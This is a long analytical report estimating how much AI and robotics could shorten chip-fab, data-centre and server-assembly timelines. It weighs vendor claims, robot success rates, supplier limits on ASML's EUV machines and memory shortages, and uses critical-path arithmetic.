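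The students' chips are simple, and *From Prompts to Silicon* explicitly denies that a language model designed a correct chip on its own. The students used the model to write circuit code and conventional software to determine whether each version was acceptable. This seems to be the most reliable arrangement so far, and OpenAI's work with AMD also uses it.

Benchmark scores can also be misleading. *ChipBench* (2026) reports that one AI system passed 95% of an older set of circuit-design problems but only 37% of a harder one. OpenAI found that its models scored higher when they designed a processor core from written requirements than when they improved an existing one. It suggests this may be partly because a model working from requirements could leave out features of the original that didn't improve the score, though a customer might have needed them.

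### Calculating the mask

A lithography machine shines light on a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The features are so small that the light blurs them. Vivek Singh of Nvidia told the trade publication DCD that even a $300 million machine lacks the resolution to print the design directly. Engineers therefore distort the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image comes out right on the wafer. Calculating those distortions is called computational lithography. According to Nvidia, it can take 30 million hours or more of processor time for one chip's set of masks.

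NVIDIA's cuLitho is a software library that moves this calculation from ordinary processors to graphics processors. In 2024 NVIDIA reported that the calculation ran 45 times faster for masks with curved shapes in tests with TSMC, and that 350 of its systems could replace 40,000 conventional ones. In June 2026, when TSMC was using cuLitho, NVIDIA (2026) reported a much smaller improvement of 20–50% in cost effectiveness or cycle time. "Cycle time" here seems to mean the time the calculation takes, not the months a wafer spends in the fab.

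Both claims can be true. The first is mainly about speed, while the second accounts for the cost of equipment. Graphics processors are expensive, and parts of the job may still run on other machines. Neither figure comes from an independent test. The 20–50% range is the better starting point for an economic forecast.

Even the larger speedup would shorten the whole schedule only slightly. If the calculation takes two weeks in an 18-month project, running it 45 times faster would cut it to about seven and a half hours, and the project would finish about 2.5% sooner. Better masks can also raise yield by printing more accurately, but showing this requires data from finished wafers. cuLitho is largely a faster way to simulate physics, so an assessor should not attribute its whole gain to AI.

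### Finding out why wafers fail

When yield drops, engineers usually start with a map of the failed chips on each wafer. A ring of failures may point to uneven gas flow, and a line to a scratch. To find the root cause, they then check which machines the bad wafers have in common.

AI helps because fabs produce more data than people can read. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* says a batch of 25 wafers may go through 1,000 to 2,000 closely linked steps in an advanced fab, compared with 200 to 500 for older chips. The full records for a batch can fill 300 to 800 gigabytes. Image-recognition software can sort pictures of defects, and a language model can search maintenance logs for similar cases. TSMC uses Nvidia's software for defect inspection and process control. Nvidia says this has improved detection and significantly reduced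 process variation, but gives no figures for either.

A test can flag more possible causes of bad wafers without identifying the actual one. If a process has 1,500 steps and each has five possible machines, there are 7,500 combinations of machine and step to check. A test that wrongly flags 1% of the combinations that are not at fault will produce about 75 false positives. Better statistics can reduce that number, but they cannot separate two causes that always occur together. If every bad wafer went through furnace 3 and then etcher 7, and no wafer went through only one of them, the records cannot show which machine is at fault.

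Engineers can run an experiment to separate the effects of furnace 3 and etcher 7. They can split a batch, send some wafers through furnace 3 and a different etcher, send others through a different furnace and etcher 7, and compare the results. AI can propose the split and choose the most informative wafers, but the fab still has to process them.

The causes also interact. A slightly wide hole may do no harm unless the next layer is slightly out of line, in which case the two errors together cause a short circuit. A process with 1,000 steps has 499,500 possible pairs of steps, and even more groups of three. Most pairs don't matter, and engineers know enough physics to ignore them. In the few pairs that do matter, the two steps may be far apart in the process, and testing either step alone will miss the fault.

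A simulation could replace the test wafers only if it reproduced these interactions accurately enough. The simulated etcher in the Lam experiment modelled one step, and its makers adjusted it until it matched real results qualitatively. A 2024 talk about the project, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, described the simulation as "not precisely predictive". Small errors are serious when the tolerance is a few atoms wide and hundreds of later steps depend on the result. More data would help, but according to Semiconductor Engineering, clean data is scarce for each new combination of materials, which holds back process development and efforts to raise yield.

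Imperfect simulations are still useful. *Analytics-statistics mixed training and its fitness to semisupervised manufacturing* found that even partly correct simulated data improved a neural network's predictions for an etching process. Nvidia says its software makes TSMC's chemistry simulations 50 times faster on average, so engineers can reject many more bad ideas before they use a wafer. This should reduce the number of test wafers per improvement, though probably by much less than a factor of 50, because engineers will still need wafers for the questions they can't settle by simulation.

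### Faster engineering and more chips

Most of these gains shorten a project or make a chip better, but they don't increase the number of chips made. If a chip is ready six months early, the fab still makes the same number of wafers in those six months, because it would otherwise have been making an older chip. The new chip may do more calculations, which is how the chip technology loop raises computing power without more manufacturing. Jalapeño took only nine months to design, but Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have a limited number of systems in place that year.

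Smaller circuits can increase the number of chips made from each wafer. If the two Jalapeño units took up 40% of the chip (an assumed figure) and shrank by 11%, the whole chip could be about 4% smaller, and a wafer that held 60 chips would then hold 62 or 63. The designers may prefer to fill the freed space with more arithmetic units, and any extra chips would still need memory and packaging.

Better process engineering has a more direct effect, because it raises yield. Suppose a new fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each, and its yield rises steadily from 40% to 70% over its first year. It would make about 3.96 million working chips that year. If AI helped the engineers reach 70% in six months, the fab would make 4.5 million, about 14% more. From the second year on, it would make no more chips than it would have without AI, unless the engineers could also raise the yield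 above 70%.

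## Judging what can be automated in data-centre construction and server assembly

A chip adds no computing power until someone builds it into a server and connects the server to electricity and cooling. People still do most of this work. A server factory has a level floor and repeats one job thousands of times, while a building site changes every day and each crew leaves when its part is done. For construction, an assessor also has to check whether the hours a machine saves make the data centre open sooner.

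### A large site, stage by stage

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe began building for Oracle and OpenAI in June 2024, is one of the better-documented recent sites. In January 2025 more than 1,000 construction workers were on site, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). By May two buildings were up, and EnergyNow (2025) described thousands of people working day and night on six more. One contractor told the trade publisher ACP that it had about 1,800 craft workers at Abilene at the peak, and that its crews in West Texas came from 37 states.

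TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* gave mid-2026 as the completion date for the last six buildings. On that schedule, 1.2 gigawatts of capacity would have taken about two years to build. Texas Standard later gave the completion date as the end of 2026.

OpenAI has estimated that a 5-gigawatt campus would create 14,000 construction jobs, or 2,800 per gigawatt. At that rate Abilene would need about 3,400, which fits the reports from the site. But a construction job can last six weeks or two years, so these figures don't measure hours of work. The yearly injury summaries in which US employers must record total hours worked would be a better source. An assessor would need summaries from many employers, because large sites of this kind depend on many contractors and subcontractors, as Time (2026) describes in an investigation of injuries at Abilene.

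The table below divides a build into six stages. The durations are rough planning assumptions for one large building, and they don't add up to the length of the project because the stages overlap. The cost shares come from Turner & Townsend's *Data Center Construction Cost Index 2025-2026*, as summarised by ConstructConnect, and exclude the servers. General contractors' fees make up roughly the remaining 10%.

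| Stage | Main trades | Rough duration | Share of construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site work and foundations | Surveyors, heavy-equipment operators, concrete workers | 2–5 months | Not listed separately |
| Structure | Ironworkers, crane operators, roofers | 3–6 months | 9–14% |
| Electrical systems | Electricians, cable installers | 6–12 months | 48–54% |
| Cooling and other mechanical systems | Pipefitters, welders, cooling technicians | 5–10 months | 22–33% |
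| Racks and networking | Server and network technicians, electricians | 1–3 months | Not listed separately |
| Commissioning (testing everything together) | Controls specialists, electricians, cooling technicians | 2–5 months | Not listed separately |

Labour shares by stage are much harder to find. TradesmenUp, a blog about the trades, suggests that commissioning needs perhaps 5–15% of the peak construction workforce. Cost shares are a poor substitute because they include equipment as well as labour. Half the construction budget goes on electrical systems, and much of that buys switchgear, generators and transformers. The newsletter Bricks & Bytes describes electricians as "driving" 45–70% of the cost of a build, but that figure only makes sense if it includes the equipment they install. A robot that halved electricians' hours would therefore cut the total cost by far less than a quarter.

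It could still matter a great deal, because electricians are scarce. A house-builder in Abilene told The Texas Tribune that his houses take two months longer to build than before the data centres came. Oxford Economics finds that construction costs in the main data-centre markets are rising about twice as fast as the US average, partly because of competition for skilled workers. Superintendents, who run the site day to day, are among the hardest people to hire, according to the consultancy magazine ThinkSet. Much of their job is keeping crews out of each other's way and deciding what to do when a delivery doesn't arrive, so a robot that drills or lifts will not relieve that shortage.

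### Moving the work into a factory

Prefabrication is the most established way to reduce labour on site. Factory workers mount equipment such as switchgear, batteries and controls in a steel frame or container, wire it together and test it. A truck takes the module to the site, a crane sets it down, and a small crew connects it to the site's power, pipes and data cables. Contractors have long bought prefabricated electrical rooms and sections of pipework.

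Prefabrication moves most of the work to a factory rather than eliminating it. It can still shorten the schedule, because factory workers can build a module while another crew pours the foundations. The factory workers also repeat the same job indoors without travelling between sites, and robots are easier to add later in a factory than on a construction site.

Nvidia wants to apply the idea to the computing hardware itself. Its DSX POD is a reference design for a containerised block of AI servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that installation could take two weeks at a prepared site. Foxconn will be the first to build the modules. It plans to assemble and test them in Houston and deliver them from early 2027, according to 财联社's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元 预计2027年初交付* (2026).

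The 14 days are a vendor's projection for a product that has not yet reached customers. The claim also assumes a "prepared" site, where somebody has already levelled the ground and brought in power and cooling. To measure the labour saved, an assessor would have to add up the hours worked in the factory and on site, from bare ground to a working data centre, and compare the total with that for a conventional build of the same capacity.

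### Machines that do one job

Autonomous earthmoving machines suit the first months of a project, when the site is open ground with few people on it. They replace the operators of bulldozers and excavators, who are probably a small part of the workforce at a site like Abilene. Indoors, the best-documented single-purpose machine is a drilling robot from the toolmaker DEWALT and August Robotics.

A data hall needs thousands of holes in its concrete floor, for the stops that hold the server racks and for the legs that support pipes and cables overhead. Workers normally measure and mark each position, then bend over a handheld drill for hours, as Fast Company Middle East describes. A drilling robot finds its own position indoors, drives to each point and drills. According to The Robot Report, four robots cut layout and drilling from eight or nine weeks to between seven and nine days.

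DEWALT (2026) claims that its downward-drilling robot drilled more than 90,000 holes with 99.97% accuracy, which would leave about 27 bad ones. The robot was being piloted for a large technology company that DEWALT does not name. BD+C's *A new downward-drilling robot helps speed data center construction* says the pilot covered ten phases of construction and that DEWALT expected to start selling the robot by mid-2026. The pilot is more than a demonstration, but all the figures come from the seller.

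The figures are at least consistent with each other. Ninety thousand holes over ten phases is 9,000 per phase. Construction Executive's *DEWALT Unveils New Drilling Robot Designed for Data Centers* (2026) gives 80 seconds for a small hole and 180 for a larger one, so a phase would take between 200 and 450 robot-hours. Four robots working ten hours a day for eight days provide 320 robot-hours, which is within that range.

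DEWALT claims that the robot took 80 weeks off the customer's construction timelines. That is eight weeks for each of ten phases, or nearly as long as the drilling takes by hand. The company seems to have added up the time saved on drilling. Whether any of the buildings opened eight weeks earlier depends on what else was holding them up.

The remaining jobs include pulling cable through overhead trays, connecting it and joining pipes, often from a ladder and next to another crew. These jobs would need general-purpose robots, which are much further from routine use on building sites than the drilling robot is. Server factories are a better place to judge general-purpose robots because conditions there are easier.

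### Foxconn's robots in Houston

An AI server rack is a cabinet of flat metal trays. Workers fit circuit boards, cooling parts, power conductors and cables into each tray, slide the trays into the rack and connect them. Instrumental, which sells inspection software to server makers, says the work is largely manual and that each rack has more than 30 trays and hundreds of connectors. Foxconn makes over 40% of the world's AI servers, and its chairman said in 2025 that the company could build 1,000 racks a week, according to The Standard.

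Foxconn's plan to use humanoid robots has attracted a lot of attention. In June 2025, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia, Foxconn in talks to deploy humanoid robots* (2025) first reported that the two companies were discussing robots for a new Nvidia server factory in Houston. Foxconn confirmed the plan that October and said the factory would be among the first to use humanoids running Nvidia's GR00T model on its production lines (Reuters, *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant*, 2025). The original target was the first quarter of 2026.

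Foxconn's deployment of humanoid robots has been small. Wei-Jiun Lee, a senior Foxconn engineer, said in spring 2026 that the company would put "fewer than 10" on one server line in mid-April (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026, *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*). The models Foxconn demonstrated have wheels instead of legs, and they moved parts and tightened screws. Lee had no timeline for harder tasks.

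Foxconn had more than ten humanoid robots in Texas by 30 October, according to Reuters' *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (2026). The head of the Foxconn unit responsible said they were "for internal use", so it is unclear how many were building servers for customers. Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston, so a dozen or so robots can have little effect on output. An assessor following this trial should ask how many trays the robots finish per shift and how often a person has to step in. The humanoid form may also matter less than the headlines suggested. Liao (2026), in *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*, notes that Foxconn gave more prominence to other types of robot at its 2026 technology day.

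Nvidia and Foxconn have published more informative results for robot arms. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) covered them in October, and ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* gives the details. The arms worked on test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its GB300 systems before shipment. One job was to pick up a busbar (a rigid metal conductor that distributes power), place it and screw it down at 16 points. The other was to plug in four cables.

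The robots fitted the busbar correctly more than 95% of the time and took 160 seconds, while the companies' targets are 99.5% and 124 seconds. They plugged in connectors with 90–95% success and took 40 seconds per cable, so four cables would take 160 seconds, against a target of 72. ServerNews reports that the technology is not ready for wide use, partly because the two arms are hard to coordinate.

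Raising the success rate from 95% to 99.5% would cut failures on a production line by a factor of ten. If Foxconn builds 1,000 racks a week with 30 trays each, and every tray needs one such operation, a 95% success rate leaves 1,500 trays a week for people to correct, while 99.5% leaves 150. This example shows why the target matters, but it is hypothetical because the arms have so far worked only on test trays.

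Press reports made the results sound better. The Chinese-language 世界新聞網's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光* credits the robots with a large improvement in production yield, but yield measures how many finished servers work, which is different from how often a robot completes a step. The newspaper also says that a Foxconn subsidiary built racks of Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, on a "100% automated" line. It doesn't say which tasks the line covers, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the test-tray results unless the new racks are much easier to assemble.

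*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a compute tray without internal cables. When circuit boards plug directly into each other, no person or robot has to handle a cable. As with etching machines in a fab, changing the product can do more for automation than improving the robot. Foxconn also uses AI to improve assembly done by people. NVIDIA reports that software that checks this work on video raised the share of units passing their first test by 3%.

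### How reliably robots handle cables and connectors

The best result from real production is for electric motors rather than servers. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that a robot inserted and soldered three cables in each of 108 motors, and that 322 of the 324 operations succeeded. In both failures, the software prematurely marked the cable as inserted, and the cable later came loose.

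Excluding safety pauses and slowdowns, the robot normally took 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers. Including them, the whole run took about five hours and ten minutes, or 172 seconds per motor, which is about 22% slower than the workers. The robot could still be worth having because it can work a night shift, but these figures come from one product and one short run.

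Success rates tend to be lower when the parts vary. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) describes a robot that learned from human demonstrations to insert five types of connector, using a camera and a force sensor. It succeeded 92.8% of the time on average, which the researchers conclude is too low for industry. Collecting the demonstrations took about an hour, but the robot needs new ones for each new connector.

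Soft cables are even harder for machines to handle. In *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026), a machine fitted a ribbon cable into its plastic housing in 67 of 80 attempts (about 84%). In separate tests, it lined up the cable correctly in 43 of 50 attempts and, once the cable was straight, inserted it fully in 49 of 50. Alignment was the main problem, so a design that holds the cable in a known position would prevent most of the failures.

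Small tests cannot show the reliability that a factory needs. *MCFR* (2026) tested a new method on eight variants of the small connectors that join circuit boards, with 50 trials each. Even if all 50 trials of a variant succeeded, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 consecutive successes (0.995^600 is about 5%).

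It also matters how many attempts a success rate allows. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* reports 99% success on precise tasks, including seating graphics cards in their slots, with up to eight attempts allowed at each subtask. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded 44% of the time would reach 99% within eight tries. These robots adjusted each attempt to the last failure, so their first-attempt success rate could be higher or lower than 44%. Retrying is fine when a card fails to seat, but it doesn't help once the robot has bent a pin.

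These results make it reasonable to assume that robots can soon do selected server-assembly steps with a person nearby to fix mistakes, but not that one robot can switch between all the cables and connectors in a rack. The same robots would probably do worse on a building site, where cables aren't held in known positions and the next connection may be behind a pipe.

### What robots on site cannot shorten

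A developer can finish a building before the equipment to power it arrives. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* gives waiting times of 68 to 113 weeks for the pad-mounted transformers that reduce the grid's voltage for a site, 60 to 100 weeks for generators, and 38 to 63 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear, which routes power and disconnects faults. Robots at the data centre can't shorten these waits, though automation in the factories that make the equipment might eventually do so.

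The wait for a grid connection can be even longer, judging by Akimitsu's figure of about five years for new US generators. Some developers generate their own power instead, which requires turbines, a gas supply and an air-quality permit. The plans at Abilene, for example, included a 360.5-megawatt gas plant for backup, with an application dating from January 2025.

Governments can also delay data centres. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for them. For a project still waiting for approval, each day of the pause can delay the opening by a day, however fast its crews or robots work. A project already approved can carry on building. So a forecaster estimating the effect of construction robots in Texas should first separate the planned capacity that has permission to connect from the capacity that doesn't.

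Lordstown, Ohio, the site of another Stargate project, has banned future data centres, according to Epoch AI, which also lists financing and equipment purchases as obstacles to the wider programme. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. The software company Archdesk cites an analysis by Sightline Climate, which found that about 16 gigawatts of data centres were due for completion in 2026 but only about 5 were under construction at the time. Sightline expected 30–50% of the total to be delayed until 2027 or later. Faster construction can do little for a project that hasn't started because it lacks power or money.

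### Hours saved and days saved

The drilling robot shows how far apart the two measures may be. Suppose a crew of eight, working 50 hours a week, takes eight and a half weeks to mark and drill the floor of one building, or 3,400 hours of work. Four robots with two people tending them take eight ten-hour days, or 160 hours of human work. The robots save 3,240 hours of work and about seven weeks on that task.

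Suppose the floor is ready for drilling in week 20, and installing the racks takes six weeks after the drilling. The racks are in place halfway through week 35 if people drill, and seven weeks earlier if robots do. Commissioning can't begin until the switchgear is also installed, which takes six weeks from delivery. The crew size and these durations are assumptions, but a delivery in week 50 is in the middle of CRE Daily's range for switchgear ordered on the first day of the project. To get either of the two earlier deliveries in the table, the developer would have to order before construction begins.

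| Switchgear delivered after | Commissioning can start, drilling by hand | Commissioning can start, drilling by robot | Hours saved | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 56 weeks | 56 weeks | 3,240 | 0 |
| 26 weeks | 34.5 weeks | 32 weeks | 3,240 | About 18 |
| 20 weeks | 34.5 weeks | 27.5 weeks | 3,240 | 49 |

The robot does the same job in every row, but it brings the opening forward only when drilling is on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the shortest possible duration of the project. In the first row, the developer could bring the opening forward by 35 days, without saving any labour hours, by ordering the switchgear five weeks earlier.

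The hours saved are useful even in the first row. They are a small part of the total, since 1,800 workers on 50-hour weeks do 90,000 hours of work a week, but the eight people who would have drilled that floor can work on another building. If a shortage of workers limits how many sites a contractor can run at once, robots could increase the data-centre capacity built each year without making any single project faster. If the shortage is of transformers or grid approvals, robots would mostly lower the cost.

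## Finding the steps that limit how fast output can grow

Adding chip capacity has a longer critical path than building a data centre, and some of the steps happen in other companies' factories long before the first wafer is made. To find the steps that limit output growth, an assessor can draw the path, mark what holds up each step, and calculate how much time AI and robots could save.

### Drawing the critical path

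The limiting steps are easiest to find by working backwards from a fab that makes chips at a good yield. Engineers can raise the yield only once the machines are running. Technicians can install the machines only once the clean room is ready and the machines have arrived. The clean room needs a building, and the building needs a site with permits, water and a grid connection. Toolmakers build the machines while construction crews build the fab, so installation, and therefore output, has to wait for whichever finishes later.

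Fab construction takes about 18 months in Taiwan and about 38 in the United States. Much of the gap probably comes from things people could change, such as permits, working hours and crew experience, because concrete hardens at the same speed in both countries. Texas Instruments began production at a fab in Sherman, Texas, three and a half years after breaking ground, according to a news item in I-Connect007's *SEMI Reports Global 300mm Fab Equipment Spending Expected to Total $374 Billion*. That period also includes installing the machines.

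An EUV machine typically arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. Assembly generally takes four to five months, or seven to nine including set-up inside the fab, according to sources found by an engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States. These figures matched the engineer's own experience. After set-up, wafers take months to go through the fab, and leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years to reach a good yield.

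If each step started only after the previous one finished, a project would take between 33 months (18 for construction, 3 for set-up and 12 for yield) and 66 months (38, 4 and 24). In practice, projects overlap some steps, for instance by installing machines in one hall while crews finish building the next.

### A 36-month example

Each step then has to be divided according to what it waits for. AI could do desk work, such as design, scheduling and data analysis, without robots, but would need them for manual work. The last column of the table covers waits that neither AI nor robots can shorten directly, such as a permit review, concrete hardening or wafers going through the fab. The numbers are illustrative and based on an assumed yield ramp of three rounds, each with three months for processing the wafers and one for analysing the results.

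| Step | Total months | Desk work | Manual work | Physical processes, suppliers and permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and permits | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Building and clean room | 17 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Installing and testing machines | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Yield ramp | 12 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Whole project | 36 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

The new duration follows from a formula that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law:

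T′ = T(1 − s + s/k)

T is the current duration, s is the share of that time that AI or robots can speed up, k is the factor by which they speed it up, and T′ is the new duration. s has to be measured in time on the critical path, not labour hours.

Desk work takes 8 of the project's 36 months, so its share of the time, s, is 8/36, or about 0.22. If AI did this work ten times faster, the project would take 28.8 months. If AI did it instantly, the project would still take 28 months. A forecaster should therefore put more effort into estimating s than into arguing about whether AI will be ten or a hundred times faster than people.

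When robots speed up the manual work as well, each kind of work has its own s and k, and the savings add up. Robots that did the manual work twice as fast would shorten the project to 21.8 months. The project would still take 14 months if the AI and robots were infinitely fast.

The formula assumes that every step remains necessary, but AI could also remove some. If better diagnosis let engineers reach a good yield in two rounds of wafers instead of three, the project with AI alone would take 25.7 months rather than 28.8, a saving of 3.1 months. Doing the analysis in each round ten times faster saves 2.7 months over all three rounds. Evidence that AI reduces the number of rounds is therefore more valuable than evidence that it analyses data quickly.

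The critical path can also move. In the example, the EUV machine arrives in month 18 and the clean room is ready after 20 months, so the clean room is the limiting step. If AI does the desk work, the clean room is ready after 16.4 months, and the machine's delivery becomes the limiting step.

| EUV machine arrives | Project today | Desk work 10 times faster | Manual work also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
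| By month 10 | 36 months | 28.8 months | 21.8 months |
| In month 18 | 36 months | 30.4 months | 29.4 months |
| In month 26 | 42 months | 38.4 months | 37.4 months |

The robots save seven months in the first row but only one in the other two. To be in the first row, a chipmaker would generally have to order the machine before the project begins. The last row is realistic at present. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) says ASML is increasingly receiving orders for 2028. An order placed in October 2026 for delivery in 2028 would take between 15 and 26 months.

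### How many EUV machines ASML can build

The critical path gives the opening date of one fab. Growth in world output also depends on how many fabs can get machines each year. For advanced processors, ASML is therefore the obvious supplier to examine.

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for around 65 in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was looking into adding another 30% for 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML plans the same percentage increases for immersion DUV machines, which use deep-ultraviolet light to print coarser patterns, from around 130 in 2026.

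By the time of the next quarterly report, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, was saying that even the planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% increase. ASML has not published new targets. A forecaster should treat the 65 as a plan for a year that is nearly over, the 85 as a firm intention and the 110 as a possibility.

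ASML's suppliers may limit its growth more than its own buildings do. A summary in Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) says the company is trying to meet demand from its existing sites without new clean-room space. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 mentions about 900 suppliers of parts and modules for its products, and the company acknowledges that it can grow only if they keep up. It also lists its heavy dependence on a few suppliers of single-source components as a risk.

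The optics are the best-known example. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss is the only supplier of these mirrors, which must be smooth to a fraction of a nanometre. Zeiss polishes each mirror, repeatedly measures and corrects the remaining errors, then coats the surface with many thin layers that reflect the light.

If Zeiss could make only 20% more sets of mirrors in 2027 while every other supplier managed 30%, ASML could complete about 78 machines instead of 85, unless it had spare sets in stock. Faster assembly or robots in ASML's own factory would not raise that number. AI might help Zeiss choose better corrections, so that each mirror needs fewer rounds of polishing and measurement. For a much larger increase, Zeiss would probably need more polishing and measuring equipment, which other specialised companies have to build.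 An assessor should follow the chain back until reaching a supplier that can expand quickly.

### What the fab pipeline shows

Terry Tsao of the industry association SEMI counts nearly 89 fabs that companies are planning or building for 2026–2030, and expects another 50 for 2030–2035 (Han, 2026, *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035*). The first figure averages about 18 a year, which matches the 18 fabs due to start construction in 2025, according to a headline in SEMI's *Fab Forecast Article Archive*. The two counts may use different definitions, but they don't suggest that companies are building fabs at a faster rate.

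The number of fabs is a weak measure of capacity. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) covers more than 1,600 facilities, including over 145 future fabs and production lines. A fab in such a list can be a small line for power chips or a giant plant for AI processors. Companies also cancel or postpone projects, and some add machines to an existing building, which increases output but not the number of fabs.

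Spending on equipment is more informative, because machines are the largest part of a fab's cost and companies buy most of them shortly before they need them. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook* (2026) projects that spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs will rise 31% to $149 billion in 2026, then grow by 16% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 18% in 2029, before falling 6% in 2030. Some of this growth will come from higher prices rather than more machines. The forecast looks like a strong version of the industry's usual cycle rather than growth that keeps accelerating.

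### The memory shortage

The number of complete AI accelerators that companies can make in a year is roughly the smallest of three numbers: how many they have processors for, how many they have high-bandwidth memory for, and how many they can package. If they have processors for 10 million, memory for 8 million and packaging capacity for 9 million, they can make about 8 million. Making 20% more processors would only add to the stock of unfinished parts, because there would be no memory to go with them.

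Memory production, like processor production, is hard to expand because the fabs need their own clean rooms and EUV machines and have their own yield problems. HBM also needs roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. If a company moves 10% of its DRAM wafers to HBM, it loses 10% of its ordinary DRAM output and gains only a third as many gigabytes of HBM. Phones, computers and the rest of the AI server need ordinary DRAM, so switching production moves part of the shortage to other products.

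ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says the company's largest customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply until at least 2028. Memory makers are spending heavily in response, and accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects its sales to memory makers to rise by about 75% this year. SEMI also closely links South Korea's investment outlook to AI demand for memory.

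If an extra machine reaches a memory fab in December 2026 and the clean room is ready, it would add finished HBM to the supply from about late summer or autumn 2027. Set-up takes three or four months, the first wafers take another three, and stacking, testing and packaging take two or three more. If the fab has no room for the machine, the date depends on when construction finishes.

### A fab engineer's estimate

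The Samsung engineer has tried to estimate from these limits how much faster chip capacity would grow if AI could do all desk work at ten times human speed, starting tomorrow. An industry projection puts growth in advanced capacity (7 nanometres and below) at 14% a year. The engineer estimates that AI would raise this to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. For chip capacity of all kinds, growth would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%.

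In both cases the growth rate is 20–30% higher, which is easy to misread as 20–30 percentage points higher. Doubling times make the size of the change clearer. If capacity grows at a rate of g a year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Case | Growth a year | Doubling time | Capacity after three years (now = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | 5.3 years | 148 |
| Low end of the estimate | 16.8% | 4.5 years | 159 |
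| High end of the estimate | 18.2% | 4.1 years | 165 |

After three years, the world would have about 8–11% more advanced capacity than without the AI.

The engineer's main reasons are that suppliers limit the number of EUV machines, that engineers need real wafers to improve yield, and that chemical processes and durability tests take a fixed time. Better planning would shorten construction by three to six months. Humanoid robots would add little, because leading fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair. Chipmakers would want months of testing before they trusted a robot with an expensive machine, whereas they could train an entry-level technician in eight to ten weeks.

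The engineer has more than three years' experience with AI in fabs, so the account of the limits is worth taking seriously, but the numbers deserve less weight. The engineer calls the 20–30% uplift a guess and gives no calculation connecting it with the time saved on each step. The post also gives ASML's output as 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. ASML's plan confirms the yearly figure.

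The illustrative fab project gives a rough check on the engineer's guess. If every project finished 7.2 months sooner, and every supplier delivered that much sooner too, capacity would follow the same 14% annual growth path 0.6 years ahead of schedule. At any given date, it would be about 8% higher (1.14^0.6 ≈ 1.08). That is at the low end of what the engineer expects after three years, so the guess is at least consistent with a plausible saving of time.

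The check also shows that shortening projects speeds up growth only temporarily. Once all projects take 28.8 months instead of 36, capacity again grows at 14% a year, from a slightly higher level. For growth to stay faster, companies would have to start more projects each year or keep shortening them.

### Ways around the limits

The quickest way to get more chips is to make better use of the machines already in fabs. ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers an hour, which adds capacity much faster than new machines or fabs do, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppose chipmakers had 300 EUV machines in use and upgrades made each one 10% faster. That would add as much capacity as 30 more machines, nearly half of ASML's planned output for 2026. A fab would benefit fully only if its other machines could keep up.

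New machines are getting faster too. ASML reports that its standard EUV machine went from 160 to 230 wafers an hour between two generations, and a model due in early 2027 should process 260. If all 85 machines in 2027 were of that type, they could process as many wafers as about 96 current ones. The engineer's estimate is for fab capacity, measured in wafers, so it leaves out most of what AI could add by improving yield. Raising yield from 70% to 77% would give 10% more working chips from the same wafers. These gains could plausibly add as much over three years as the engineer's whole uplift, though each can happen only once.

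Fixed physical times limit growth less when companies can build many fabs in parallel. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength whether a company is building one fab or fifty. A fixed time like this delays the first new capacity, but it doesn't limit how much capacity arrives after the delay. A company could also put up empty buildings in advance, so that new capacity doesn't have to wait for construction. Since the building costs much less than the machines inside it, this can be a reasonable gamble when demand is growing. But fifty fabs would still need fifty sets of machines, so machine suppliers can still limit how fast output grows.

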